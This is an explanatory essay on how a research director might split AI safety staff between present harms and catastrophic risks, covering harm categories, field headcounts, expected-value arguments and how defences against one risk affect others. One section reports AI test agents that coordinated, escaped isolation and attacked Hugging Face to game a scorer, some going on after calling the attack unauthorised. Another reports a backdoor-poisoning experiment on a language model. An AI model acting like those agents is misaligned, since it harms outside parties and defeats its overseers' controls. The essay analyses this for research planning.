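# Whether work on one kind of AI harm helps with others, and how to divide safety researchers between near-term and long-term risks

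## What near-term and long-term AI risks are, and who works on them

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. The work people usually call near-term deals with systems already in use, which can give unsafe medical advice, leak personal data, treat some groups worse than others or make fraud cheaper. The work people usually call long-term deals with systems much more capable than today's, and with the possibility that humanity permanently loses control of them or does not survive them.

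Suppose the director of a research institute has to divide a fixed staff of 100 researchers between harms from current AI systems and risks from much more capable ones. Her decision depends partly on which harms matter more, and people disagree about that on both moral and factual grounds. She also needs to know what each category includes, how many people elsewhere already work on it, and whether work on one also helps with the other.

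### Four meanings in two labels

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are a poor guide to how risks differ. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that published definitions mix four different ideas, sometimes within a single definition. For instance, a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is far more advanced. The table lists the four dimensions, with one example harm placed on each.

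| Dimension | What varies | Example harm and its place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI system is | Biased predictive policing: narrow systems that police forces already use |
| Impacts | How far ahead the effects fall | Slow erosion of privacy norms by data-hungry applications: effects far ahead |
| Certainty | How well people understand the harm | Self-driving car accidents: concrete and fairly well understood |
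| Extremity | How large the harm could be | A superhuman system that threatens human existence: the far extreme |

All four are matters of degree, and a harm can sit near the "near" end of one and the "far" end of another. Privacy norms are the clearest case. The systems that erode them exist now, while the full effect may take decades to appear. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect problems of this kind, including injustices that current algorithms could make very hard to reverse, because neither label fits them. They also point to effects five to ten years out, which tend to fall between the two camps. (Both place their own research in this neglected region, so they have some stake in the point.)

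Confusion between the dimensions has also led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered that Bostrom's argument never assumed an early date. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. They suspect that much of the hostility between the camps has a similar source, because the most extreme harms tend to be the least certain. A researcher who wants solid evidence and one who wants to prevent the worst outcomes therefore end up working on different problems.

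Capability is probably the most workable basis for dividing up researchers, because it determines whether anyone can experiment on a system yet. From here on, a near-term risk means harm from AI systems that exist or are about to reach users. A long-term risk means harm expected mainly from much more capable systems, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control. This second definition doesn't include a date, so a long-term risk could be two years away.

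### A working list of harms

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are too coarse for deciding how to divide safety researchers. A more useful starting point is the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in the UK. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), published in February. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks, and sorts the risks into three categories. *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), lists eight groups of risk within those categories.

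| Category | Meaning | Risk groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Someone uses AI to do harm on purpose | Criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | A system fails or operates outside its intended limits | Reliability problems; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Wide use of AI harms society | Labour market impacts; risks to human autonomy |

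The definitions follow Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* gives scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as examples of criminal activity. It also notes that some of the risks already cause harm, while others remain uncertain but potentially severe.

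The categories group risks by how the harm comes about, regardless of when. Malfunctions therefore include both loss of control and a chatbot that gives misleading information, which is the example in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. This helps the director, who can assign people to "reliability" or "cyberattacks" without first deciding which of them is near-term.

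The report's eight groups have no heading for bias or privacy loss, both of which the director needs in her plan. This is perhaps because the report concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable models, while many familiar cases of bias involve narrower systems. Adding these two gives her ten harm categories, each a group of harms that she treats as one item in the plan.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

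A plan built on the labels also goes out of date, and one did so quickly in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent (a model that carries out a long series of actions on a computer by itself) has to break into a flawed piece of software and retrieve a hidden item of data. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another.

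Both barriers failed. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

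The agents' purpose was to pass a test. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI stresses their search for solutions online, while METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and that stealing answers was secondary. Both are reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised but carried on. None of this raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

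People used to discuss this kind of conduct, AI agents coordinating to get around their operators' controls, mainly as a danger of future systems. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The incident surprised even specialists. One of the independent investigators called it a major warning shot in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Such conduct now counts as a near-term risk under the capability definition because the systems exist. A director who classed it as long-term in 2025 would have had to reclassify it within a year.

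The incident has limits as evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes it mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and the tests ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. The incident therefore does not show that a model on the market would behave this way in ordinary use. Only three people carried out the outside investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis of some 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. The broad facts look secure because OpenAI's own account agrees with them.

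The incident is also hard to place in one harm category. It was a cyberattack, but it doesn't fit well under malicious use because no human directed it. It was also a temporary loss of control, and it arose partly from an ordinary reliability problem, since many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI judged it a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend) as much as of security. A director with separate security and alignment teams would have had reason to assign it to both.

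### How many people work on these problems

The director's 100 researchers would join a field that is small by most counts, though the counts vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, each the work of one full-time employee) in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. The fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21% a year, which would give about 730 technical FTEs in 2026 if it continued.

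The author listed known safety organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published research, with an intuitive guess as the last step. The estimated total was 604 FTEs at 67 active technical organisations, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another noticed that the figures for past years were higher in the new post and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean between 900 and 1,200 technical FTEs. The author replied that part of the increase came from a change in the model, which now uses each organisation's present size for every year since its founding. That seems a fair answer for the early years, but the current total could still be too low.

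For the director, the count's omissions are a more serious problem. The technical list has categories for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations and several kinds of alignment, but none for fairness or privacy. It includes some university groups but misses much of the academic work on biased algorithms, data protection and robustness (keeping a model dependable when its inputs are unusual or hostile). In an earlier thread, *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, the headcount's author suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the newer organisations and that the true total could be much higher. The non-technical list is more mixed and includes 15 FTEs at the AI Now Institute, which Prunkl and Whittlestone give as an example of a group focused on current systems and their immediate effects.

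So the total of 1,100 mostly measures work on long-term risks, and it can't be used to judge how many people work on near-term ones. Anyone who treats it as the size of the whole "AI safety" field will wrongly conclude that near-term harms get almost no attention, because the researchers who study them are not on the list.

A later count, covering only companies, appears in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which Mint also ran as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. At Olson's request, the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and websites for safety staff. The column reports 373 among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own; xAI did not respond.

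Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times the 2025 list's figure. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but Glass.ai's broader definition of safety staff probably explains more. It counted people working on security and on keeping chatbots from worsening users' mental health, as well as temporary fellows and participants in bug-bounty schemes. Much of the work these people do is near-term.

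Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reaches similar proportions. Across five large AI companies, it puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at the highest and under 1% at the lowest. The reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and left out misuse and policy. They also estimate that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" do iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting the model in response to its outputs. Most work on the teams that prepare commercial models for release. Including them could nearly double the size of the technical field, but it is debatable whether they should be counted, because they mostly work on making current products behave well.

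### What one more researcher adds

These numbers matter to the director because the marginal value of a researcher, meaning the good done by adding one more to a problem, depends on how many people already work on it. Marginal value usually falls as a team grows, because the first people take the easiest and most useful projects. Economists call this diminishing returns. The people already working on a problem include those she does not direct, whose work is outside effort from her point of view. If 300 people elsewhere study one harm and five study another, her next researcher may do more good on the second, even if the first harm is somewhat worse.

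Spillover is any effect that work on one problem has on progress with another, whether through techniques, knowledge, people or institutions. Better monitoring of customer-service agents, for example, might also help a laboratory catch agents that try to evade its controls. The spillover rate measures the size of this effect. At a rate of 0.3, ten researchers working on a near-term harm contribute as much to a long-term one as three researchers working on it directly. If the rate were 1 in both directions, the director could split her staff in any proportion and get the same result. At zero, researchers she moves to another problem no longer contribute anything to the problem they left. At a negative rate, work on one problem makes the other worse.

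## Deciding how much each harm should count

Before the director can divide her staff among the ten harm categories, she needs a weight for each one, meaning a number or at least a rough ranking for how much it matters to prevent that harm. Some researchers would give the most weight to harms that are happening now, and others to catastrophes that might happen later. Still others would drop this distinction and judge every project by the harm it prevents.

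### The case for present harms

A biased hiring system or a chatbot that leaks medical records has victims whom an investigator can find and interview, so nobody has to forecast whether the harm will occur. A researcher can measure the harm, try a fix and measure again, and may know within months whether the work was useful. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that technical work is much easier to do on systems that exist, and also easier to assess. However, the lessons from experiments on today's models may not carry over to future ones.

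*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) also lists several moral reasons people have given for not prioritizing the prevention of human extinction. One is a duty of repair. A company whose product has hurt people may owe them something before it owes anything to distant generations. Some philosophers also see no value in creating extra happy people, so they don't count the billions who might never be born as a loss. Others think it reasonable to refuse gambles with a tiny or unknown chance of success, however large the prize.

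Some of these reasons count against long-term work more than others. Even if we leave out future generations, an AI catastrophe could kill the eight billion people alive now. Aversion to unknown odds is a bigger problem, because it is very hard to check whether a given long-term project lowered the risk at all. But research can have uncertain benefits even when the harm is certain. A better fix for bias, for example, may change little if companies have no reason to adopt it.

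### The case for catastrophes

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because no later generation would ever live. Longtermists, who regard improving the distant future as a key moral priority, have quantified this loss. In a calculation that Thorstad quotes, Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation, which far outweighs any present harm from AI.

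A person can also put catastrophes first without caring much about the distant future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending more on prevention. They think democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument as a guide, because it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive today.

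*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a growth model. P(doom) is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The model estimates the share of consumption that a society should be willing to give up every year to remove this risk. The share is at least 10% even when p(doom) is about 1%, the very bottom of the range among AI experts. The baseline discounts the future at 3% a year, so distant generations get much less than full weight. However, the 10% figure assumes that the risk is removed completely, which no research budget can guarantee. The result supports giving the harm a high weight, but it doesn't show what one more researcher would achieve.

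The philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes an even simpler argument from risk management, which he calls *Big Bang, Low Bar*. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was replying to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" in favour of present risks. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure nearer 1 in 100. For a risk to eight billion lives, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

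Critics could object that such a rule lets anyone block anything by inventing a large enough disaster, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That seems fair if the estimates deserve some trust. But his rule only settles whether to take the risk seriously, and a director who accepts the rule could still assign five researchers to the risk or 95. Price wants work on both kinds of risk.

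### The case against a boundary

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count a project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the size of the harm. They see many catastrophic risks as larger versions of familiar ones. AI that permanently disempowers citizens by undermining democracy, for instance, would be an extreme case of what researchers on social harms already study. If funders reserve the word "safety" for catastrophes, they exclude work on smaller harms before anyone has compared the projects. Researchers also have to present experiments on current models as preparation for future ones, even when the experiments would be the same either way.

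One worry is that preventing catastrophes would then get less priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would still get priority wherever it prevents more harm than other work, but not automatically. They suspect that it would often prevent less, though they give no estimates.

Their advice about labels is sound, but to judge projects by the harm they prevent, the director still has to compare a leaked medical record with a small change in the chance of extinction.

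### Comparing harms by expected value

The usual method is to multiply three numbers:

**value of one more researcher = p × s × d**

The weight of the harm is p × s, where p is the probability that it occurs if she adds no researchers and s is its size. d is the fraction of this expected harm that one more researcher would remove, which depends on what research can do about the harm and how many people are already working on it.

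Suppose the director compares two harms. All the numbers are invented.

- Health misinformation spread by recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see in a feed) is certain to occur, so p is 1. It will cost 10,000 lives over the next decade, and one more researcher would prevent 0.1% of that. The result is 10 lives.
- An AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, and one more researcher would remove one-millionth of the risk. The result is 8,000 × p lives.

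The two kinds of work save the same number of lives in expectation when the probability of catastrophe, p, is 0.125%. If the researcher puts p at 1%, she saves 80 lives in expectation by working on catastrophe, eight times as many as by working on misinformation. But if her work removes only one part in 100 million of the catastrophic risk, the break-even probability is 12.5%. At 1%, she would then save 0.8 lives in expectation by working on catastrophe and 10 by working on misinformation.

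The two camps usually argue about p and s, but d matters just as much and is probably the number people know least about. Two well-informed people's estimates of d could easily differ by a factor of 100.

Counting future generations seems to make such details irrelevant. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives instead of eight billion, and the original one-millionth, the break-even probability drops to one in a billion, so present harms could hardly ever take priority.

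### Thorstad's objections to the arithmetic

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions but disputes their calculations. His simplest model gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries.

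Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century's value plus the expected value of everything after it, which together come to v/r. Multiplying the two gives

**f × r × v/r = f × v**

Because the starting level of risk cancels out of the calculation, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even eliminating it is worth only one century. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that whatever is saved will probably be lost soon afterwards.

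For the director, a century at today's population is very roughly eight billion full lives. Removing one-millionth of all extinction risk would therefore be worth about 8,000 lives, however likely she thinks extinction is. If AI makes up half of the total risk, removing one-millionth of the AI risk would be worth about 4,000 lives, because the other dangers remain. That is far below the longtermist figure of 100 million at a 1% risk, but far above the 10 lives from work on misinformation. Thorstad's model removes the astronomical advantage of work on extinction risk, but in this example work on present harms is worth more only if one researcher removes less than about one part in 400 million of the AI risk.

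The same correction can change policy estimates. Thorstad reworks a published analysis of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In the most favourable of the analysis's three models, the programme originally cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Assuming a 20% background risk of extinction per century raises that to between $50 and $200. If we also assume the programme lowers risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000, against about $100 for the best global health charities. Governments often value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so the programme still passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on this model. On the least favourable model, it can cost $3.1 million per year of life, which is far too much to pass.

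Thorstad also doubts that the future will hold as many people as Bostrom assumed. In one projection he cites, by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, birth rates stay low and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Adding 30 billion to those alive today would lower the director's original break-even probability from 0.125% to about 0.03%, which is still far above one in a billion. Thorstad acknowledges that population forecasts over centuries are unreliable.

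The best reply is that extinction risk may not stay constant. If humanity is passing through a short dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards, surviving that period is worth far more. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and calculates its implications. The table shows the value, in centuries of human existence, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

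| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but its own formula and table give 16.)

The longtermist case can still hold if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts both. He argues that if powerful technology makes the present dangerous, more powerful technology should make the future worse, and that hopes of humanity growing wiser are short on detail. But he deliberately leaves aside the possibility that matters most for AI safety, that advanced AI itself ends the dangerous period by managing the other risks. A director should give loss of control a very high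 weight if they expect well-controlled AI to make humanity safer for the long term, but not if they expect a long series of similar dangers.

A forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that even a constant extinction risk could be much lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed. It adds that most existential risks would not kill everyone, so they don't imply an empty future. In Thorstad's model, lowering the background risk from 10% to 1% per century raises the value of survival from 10 centuries to 100. This strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk from AI for people who think the world is otherwise fairly safe, but not for those who expect a 20% risk of extinction in every century.

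Thorstad has since disputed a leading argument for a high p, which is that advanced AI systems will tend to seek power at humanity's expense because power is useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, he reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. He adds that an agent could want some power without wanting so much that humanity permanently loses control.

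A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will act. Some of the Hugging Face agents went ahead with an attack they had described as arguably unauthorised. But a test score is a much smaller goal than control over humanity, so the incident also fits Thorstad's distinction. His paper is a good reason to be less confident in one argument for a high p, but it doesn't show that p is below 0.125%, which the director would need in her original comparison.

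### Present harms that could make a catastrophe more likely

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that some present harms deserve more weight because they also make catastrophes more likely. A risk factor in this sense raises the chance that something else will destroy humanity, or weakens people's ability to respond, even if it couldn't destroy humanity itself. One of their examples links social media feeds to a pandemic.

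| Step | Evidence for it |
| --- | --- |
| Feeds designed to hold attention promote emotional and angry posts | Published research on social media platforms |
| These posts add to polarisation and the spread of false claims | Published research, and the 2016 campaign in which Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook's feed to build like-minded groups and prime them for disinformation |
| People who believe false claims or distrust the authorities resist masks, quarantine or vaccines | Waves of misinformation during Covid-19, much of it on social media, but no measurement of how far it changed behaviour |
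| A poor response lets a much deadlier pandemic become an existential catastrophe | Reasoning only |

The evidence gets weaker at each step, and the argument depends most on the last one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the whole idea as a hypothesis and do not estimate the size of the effect. They also leave out the ways AI might help people respond to such disasters, so their paper can't show whether the net effect is harmful.

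The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed a related idea, which she calls accumulative risk. In her account, smaller AI harms could build up and weaken institutions until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. An AI catastrophe therefore need not come from a single decisive event, such as a takeover by a superhuman system.

Either argument would add to the director's total. If misinformation raised the chance of an extinction-level pandemic by 1 in 100,000, it would add 80,000 expected deaths to the 10,000 it causes directly. If it raised the chance by 1 in 10 million, it would add only 800. Nobody can tell from present evidence which probability is closer to the truth, so the argument can't support a precise weight.

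It can still help her choose among present harms. Manipulation and the erosion of trust damage a society's ability to deal with emergencies, but it is hard to see how one leaked medical record could lead to extinction. Even a real risk factor may not be the best place to intervene. Someone worried mainly about pandemics might do more good by working on vaccines than by repairing social media.

### Acting without agreement on weights

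Suppose that after reading all of this, half of the director's board would still put catastrophes first and half would put present harms first. If she averages their numbers, the first group gets its way almost entirely, because its numbers are much larger. Using the earlier example's figure of 80 lives, catastrophe work is still worth 40 after she halves it for doubt, compared with 10 for misinformation work.

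One alternative is to give the supporters of each view a share of the staff, say 50 researchers, to assign to the projects they consider best. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy popularised this approach as worldview diversification. It keeps the institute from relying entirely on one contested estimate. But someone still has to choose the shares, and the result depends on how that person counts the views. If the catastrophe group divides into longtermists and people who care about the present generation, it is unclear whether the two should now get two shares out of three. Each side may also regard the other's share as largely wasted.

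The other approach is to look for measures that both groups support for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement, as when judges agree on a ruling but not on the principle behind it. In 2021 the AI policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such agreements as a way for people concerned with near-term AI risks to cooperate with people concerned with long-term ones. For instance, the director's board might agree to fund better records of what AI agents do. Some members would want to use the records to trace leaks of personal data, and others to catch agents evading their controls.

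The two groups do not have to agree on how much each harm should count if both rank such a project highly. They may still disagree about the details. Members worried about privacy may want the institute to delete the records after a week, while those worried about loss of control may want to keep them for years. The director also has to staff projects that only one group values, and agreement on the shared project does not help with those.

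## Checking how a defence against one harm affects others

Suppose the director's privacy team trains a model to stop leaking medical records. The training changes the whole model, so it could also make the model easier to trick, or less accurate for small groups of patients. Transfer is a change in one harm, for better or worse, caused by a technical measure aimed at another. It is the easiest kind of spillover to measure, because a laboratory can test a model before and after the measure is applied.

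### Filling in the table

The director's staff can record transfers in a table with defences as rows and harms as columns. For each defence they would:

1. measure every harm on the undefended model, and also how useful the model is, for instance its accuracy on ordinary tasks;
2. add the defence, leave everything else unchanged, and repeat all the measurements;
3. write in each cell whether the harm rose or fell, by how much, and how far the result varies when they repeat the training;
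4. write the loss of usefulness in a final column.

The final column matters because a model that refuses every request would avoid leaking data or insulting people, but it would not be useful. An empty cell means nobody has checked for an effect, not that the effect is zero.

Developers often measure only the harm they were trying to reduce. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) describes a company that sees the target risk fall and concludes that its model is safer, although its defence has raised other risks. The paper argues for audits that cover several risks at once.

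Much of the table already exists for older kinds of AI. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed published results on seven defences and eight risks, which makes 56 cells. They deal mainly with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Three of the defences show the trade-offs among robustness, privacy and fairness:

- Adversarial training teaches a model with inputs that someone has altered to fool it.
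- Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model.
- Group fairness methods push a model to treat groups such as men and women alike.

The risks include evasion, where small changes to an input fool the model, and three attacks on privacy. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Data reconstruction recovers the records themselves, and attribute inference reveals a hidden trait such as race.

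| Defence | Evasion | Membership inference | Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | Unequal treatment | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | Falls (target) | Rises | Rises | Untested | Rises | Falls |
| Differential privacy | Usually rises | Falls (target) | Falls (target) | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Group fairness | Rises | Rises | Untested | Usually falls | Falls (target) | Falls |

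Each of the three defences makes at least two other risks worse and reduces accuracy. Differential privacy harms fairness because the noise it adds does the most damage where the model has few examples to learn from, which is often the case for minorities. Duddu and colleagues also cite proofs that no model can fully satisfy both differential privacy and group fairness. Compromises exist, but they lower accuracy further.

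### Why one defence changes other risks

Duddu and colleagues suspect that two properties of models explain most of these side effects. One is overfitting, which they measure as a model's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on new data. The other is memorization, which they measure one record at a time:

**memorization = chance of a correct answer with the record in the training data − chance without it**

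If a model classifies a patient correctly 95% of the time after training on her record, but 20% of the time without it, the record's memorization score is 0.75. Models tend to memorize unusual records most. An attacker can exploit memorization because a model behaves differently on records it has memorized. A defence that changes how much a model memorizes can therefore affect privacy, even if nobody intended it to.

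The framework divides the two properties into factors, such as the size of the model and the number of rare cases in the data. Arrows show whether each defence and each risk goes up or down with each factor. To predict how a defence will affect a risk, a researcher looks for factors that the two share. The risk should rise if the arrows for a shared factor point the same way and fall if they point in opposite directions. When shared factors give conflicting predictions, the researcher follows the one that the attack depends on most.

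Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors.

| Shared factor | Adversarial training | Membership inference | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of training data | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Number of rare cases | ↓ | ↑ | Falls |
| Reliance on stable features of the input | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
| Distance of training records from the model's dividing line between categories | ↑ | ↓ | Falls |
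| Difference in behaviour between training records and new ones | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |
| Model size | ↑ | ↑ | Rises |

Experiments have found that adversarial training increases the risk, although going by a simple majority of the arrows, four to two, one would expect it to fall. Adversarial training makes a model memorize altered versions of its training examples, which widens the difference in behaviour that the attacker exploits. The method gives the right prediction only because Duddu and colleagues give priority to this difference, so the prediction depends on expert judgement as well as on the arrows.

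The method fails for fairness. The only factor that adversarial training and unequal treatment share is the number of rare cases, and the arrows for it predict an improvement. But in published experiments, adversarial training widened the gaps in accuracy between categories. Duddu and colleagues treat this as an exception, because a rare category in the data need not correspond to a minority group of people. For example, a model that has become worse at recognising cats than trucks hasn't necessarily become less fair to women. This also weakens the evidence for the "Rises" in the first table.

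Group fairness methods are a more helpful case, because they should also make it harder for an attacker to infer a trait such as race from a model's outputs. These methods make outputs more alike across groups, while the attack works better when they differ. For example, if a lending model approves applicants of every race at the same rate, its decisions reveal less about anyone's race. Fairness methods also make the model rely more on stable features, which hinders the attack. Experiments and a mathematical proof support the prediction of lower risk for methods that equalise approval rates. However, one study found that an attacker who knew the fairness algorithm and its settings could still infer the trait.

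### Two predictions tested

Fourteen of the 56 cells had no published evidence, and Duddu and colleagues tested two of them on US census records. They first predicted that group fairness would make data reconstruction harder, but only for records with few attributes, because longer records are hard to reconstruct anyway. With ten attributes, the attacker's error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30, fairness made almost no difference. In the ten-attribute test, the fairness method raised the disadvantaged racial group's rate of favourable predictions from 47% of the other group's rate to 94%, and lowered the model's accuracy from 84% to 78%.

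Duddu and colleagues also predicted that explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. Explanations show how much each input contributed to a decision and can help people detect bias. In the test, an attacker who saw only the explanations had to tell whether women made up half or a tenth of the training data. With 15 attributes per record, the attacker was right 65–81% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 attributes, accuracy fell to 50–60%. Larger models also leaked more information about the make-up of the data.

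Both predictions held, but random guessing would also get both signs right one time in four. Duddu and colleagues chose these two cells because they already had convenient code for them. They also report that their method agrees with most earlier findings, though some of the arrows come from the same papers as those findings. The framework is probably most useful for deciding which cells to test first.

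### What the Amulet library adds

Testing many combinations of defences and risks is slow when every attack has its own code and data. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes a free software library that puts attacks, defences and measurements for eight risks in a common format. It reviews 11 earlier libraries and finds that none could test how a defence affects an unrelated risk.

Waheed and colleagues used Amulet to examine three little-studied pairs. Adversarial training had no clear effect on attribute inference. On census data, the attacker's accuracy rose by about two percentage points, within the five points that they generally treat as noise. On photographs of faces, accuracy at guessing race rose by almost six points at one strength of training but fell back at a higher one. Removing outliers from the training data had almost no effect on model theft, in which an attacker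 builds a copy from the model's answers. After they removed 40% of the census records, the copy still agreed with the original 99% of the time, although the original's accuracy had fallen from 85% to 78%.

Waheed and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training may make theft easier. As they increased the strength of the training on census data, agreement between the copy and the original rose from 95% to 98%. But their table for this experiment has no figure for a copy of the undefended model. In their outlier experiment, copies of an undefended census model agreed with it 99% of the time, more often than any copy of an adversarially trained model did. The two set-ups differ somewhat, so this doesn't prove that adversarial training protects against theft, but it shows why the staff need a measurement from before the defence is added.

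The most useful result for current systems comes from the language model Llama-3.2-3B. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding records to the training data with a hidden trigger that would make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. They then tested whether differential privacy, which is not meant to stop such attacks, would stop this one. The privacy setting ε measures how much a single record can influence the model, so a lower ε means stronger privacy. The table gives the attack's success rate.

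| Poisoned records, out of 67,349 | No defence | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| 67 | 99% | 2% | 4% |
| 673 | 100% | 50% | 55% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Training with differential privacy is an excellent defence against 67 poisoned records but useless against 3,367. It limits the influence of each record, but thousands of records pushing in the same direction can still change the model. Someone who tested only one of these amounts would enter the wrong result in the table. The training also lowers accuracy by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1 and up to 2 points at ε = 8, whether or not the defence works.

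### Human feedback and five other measures

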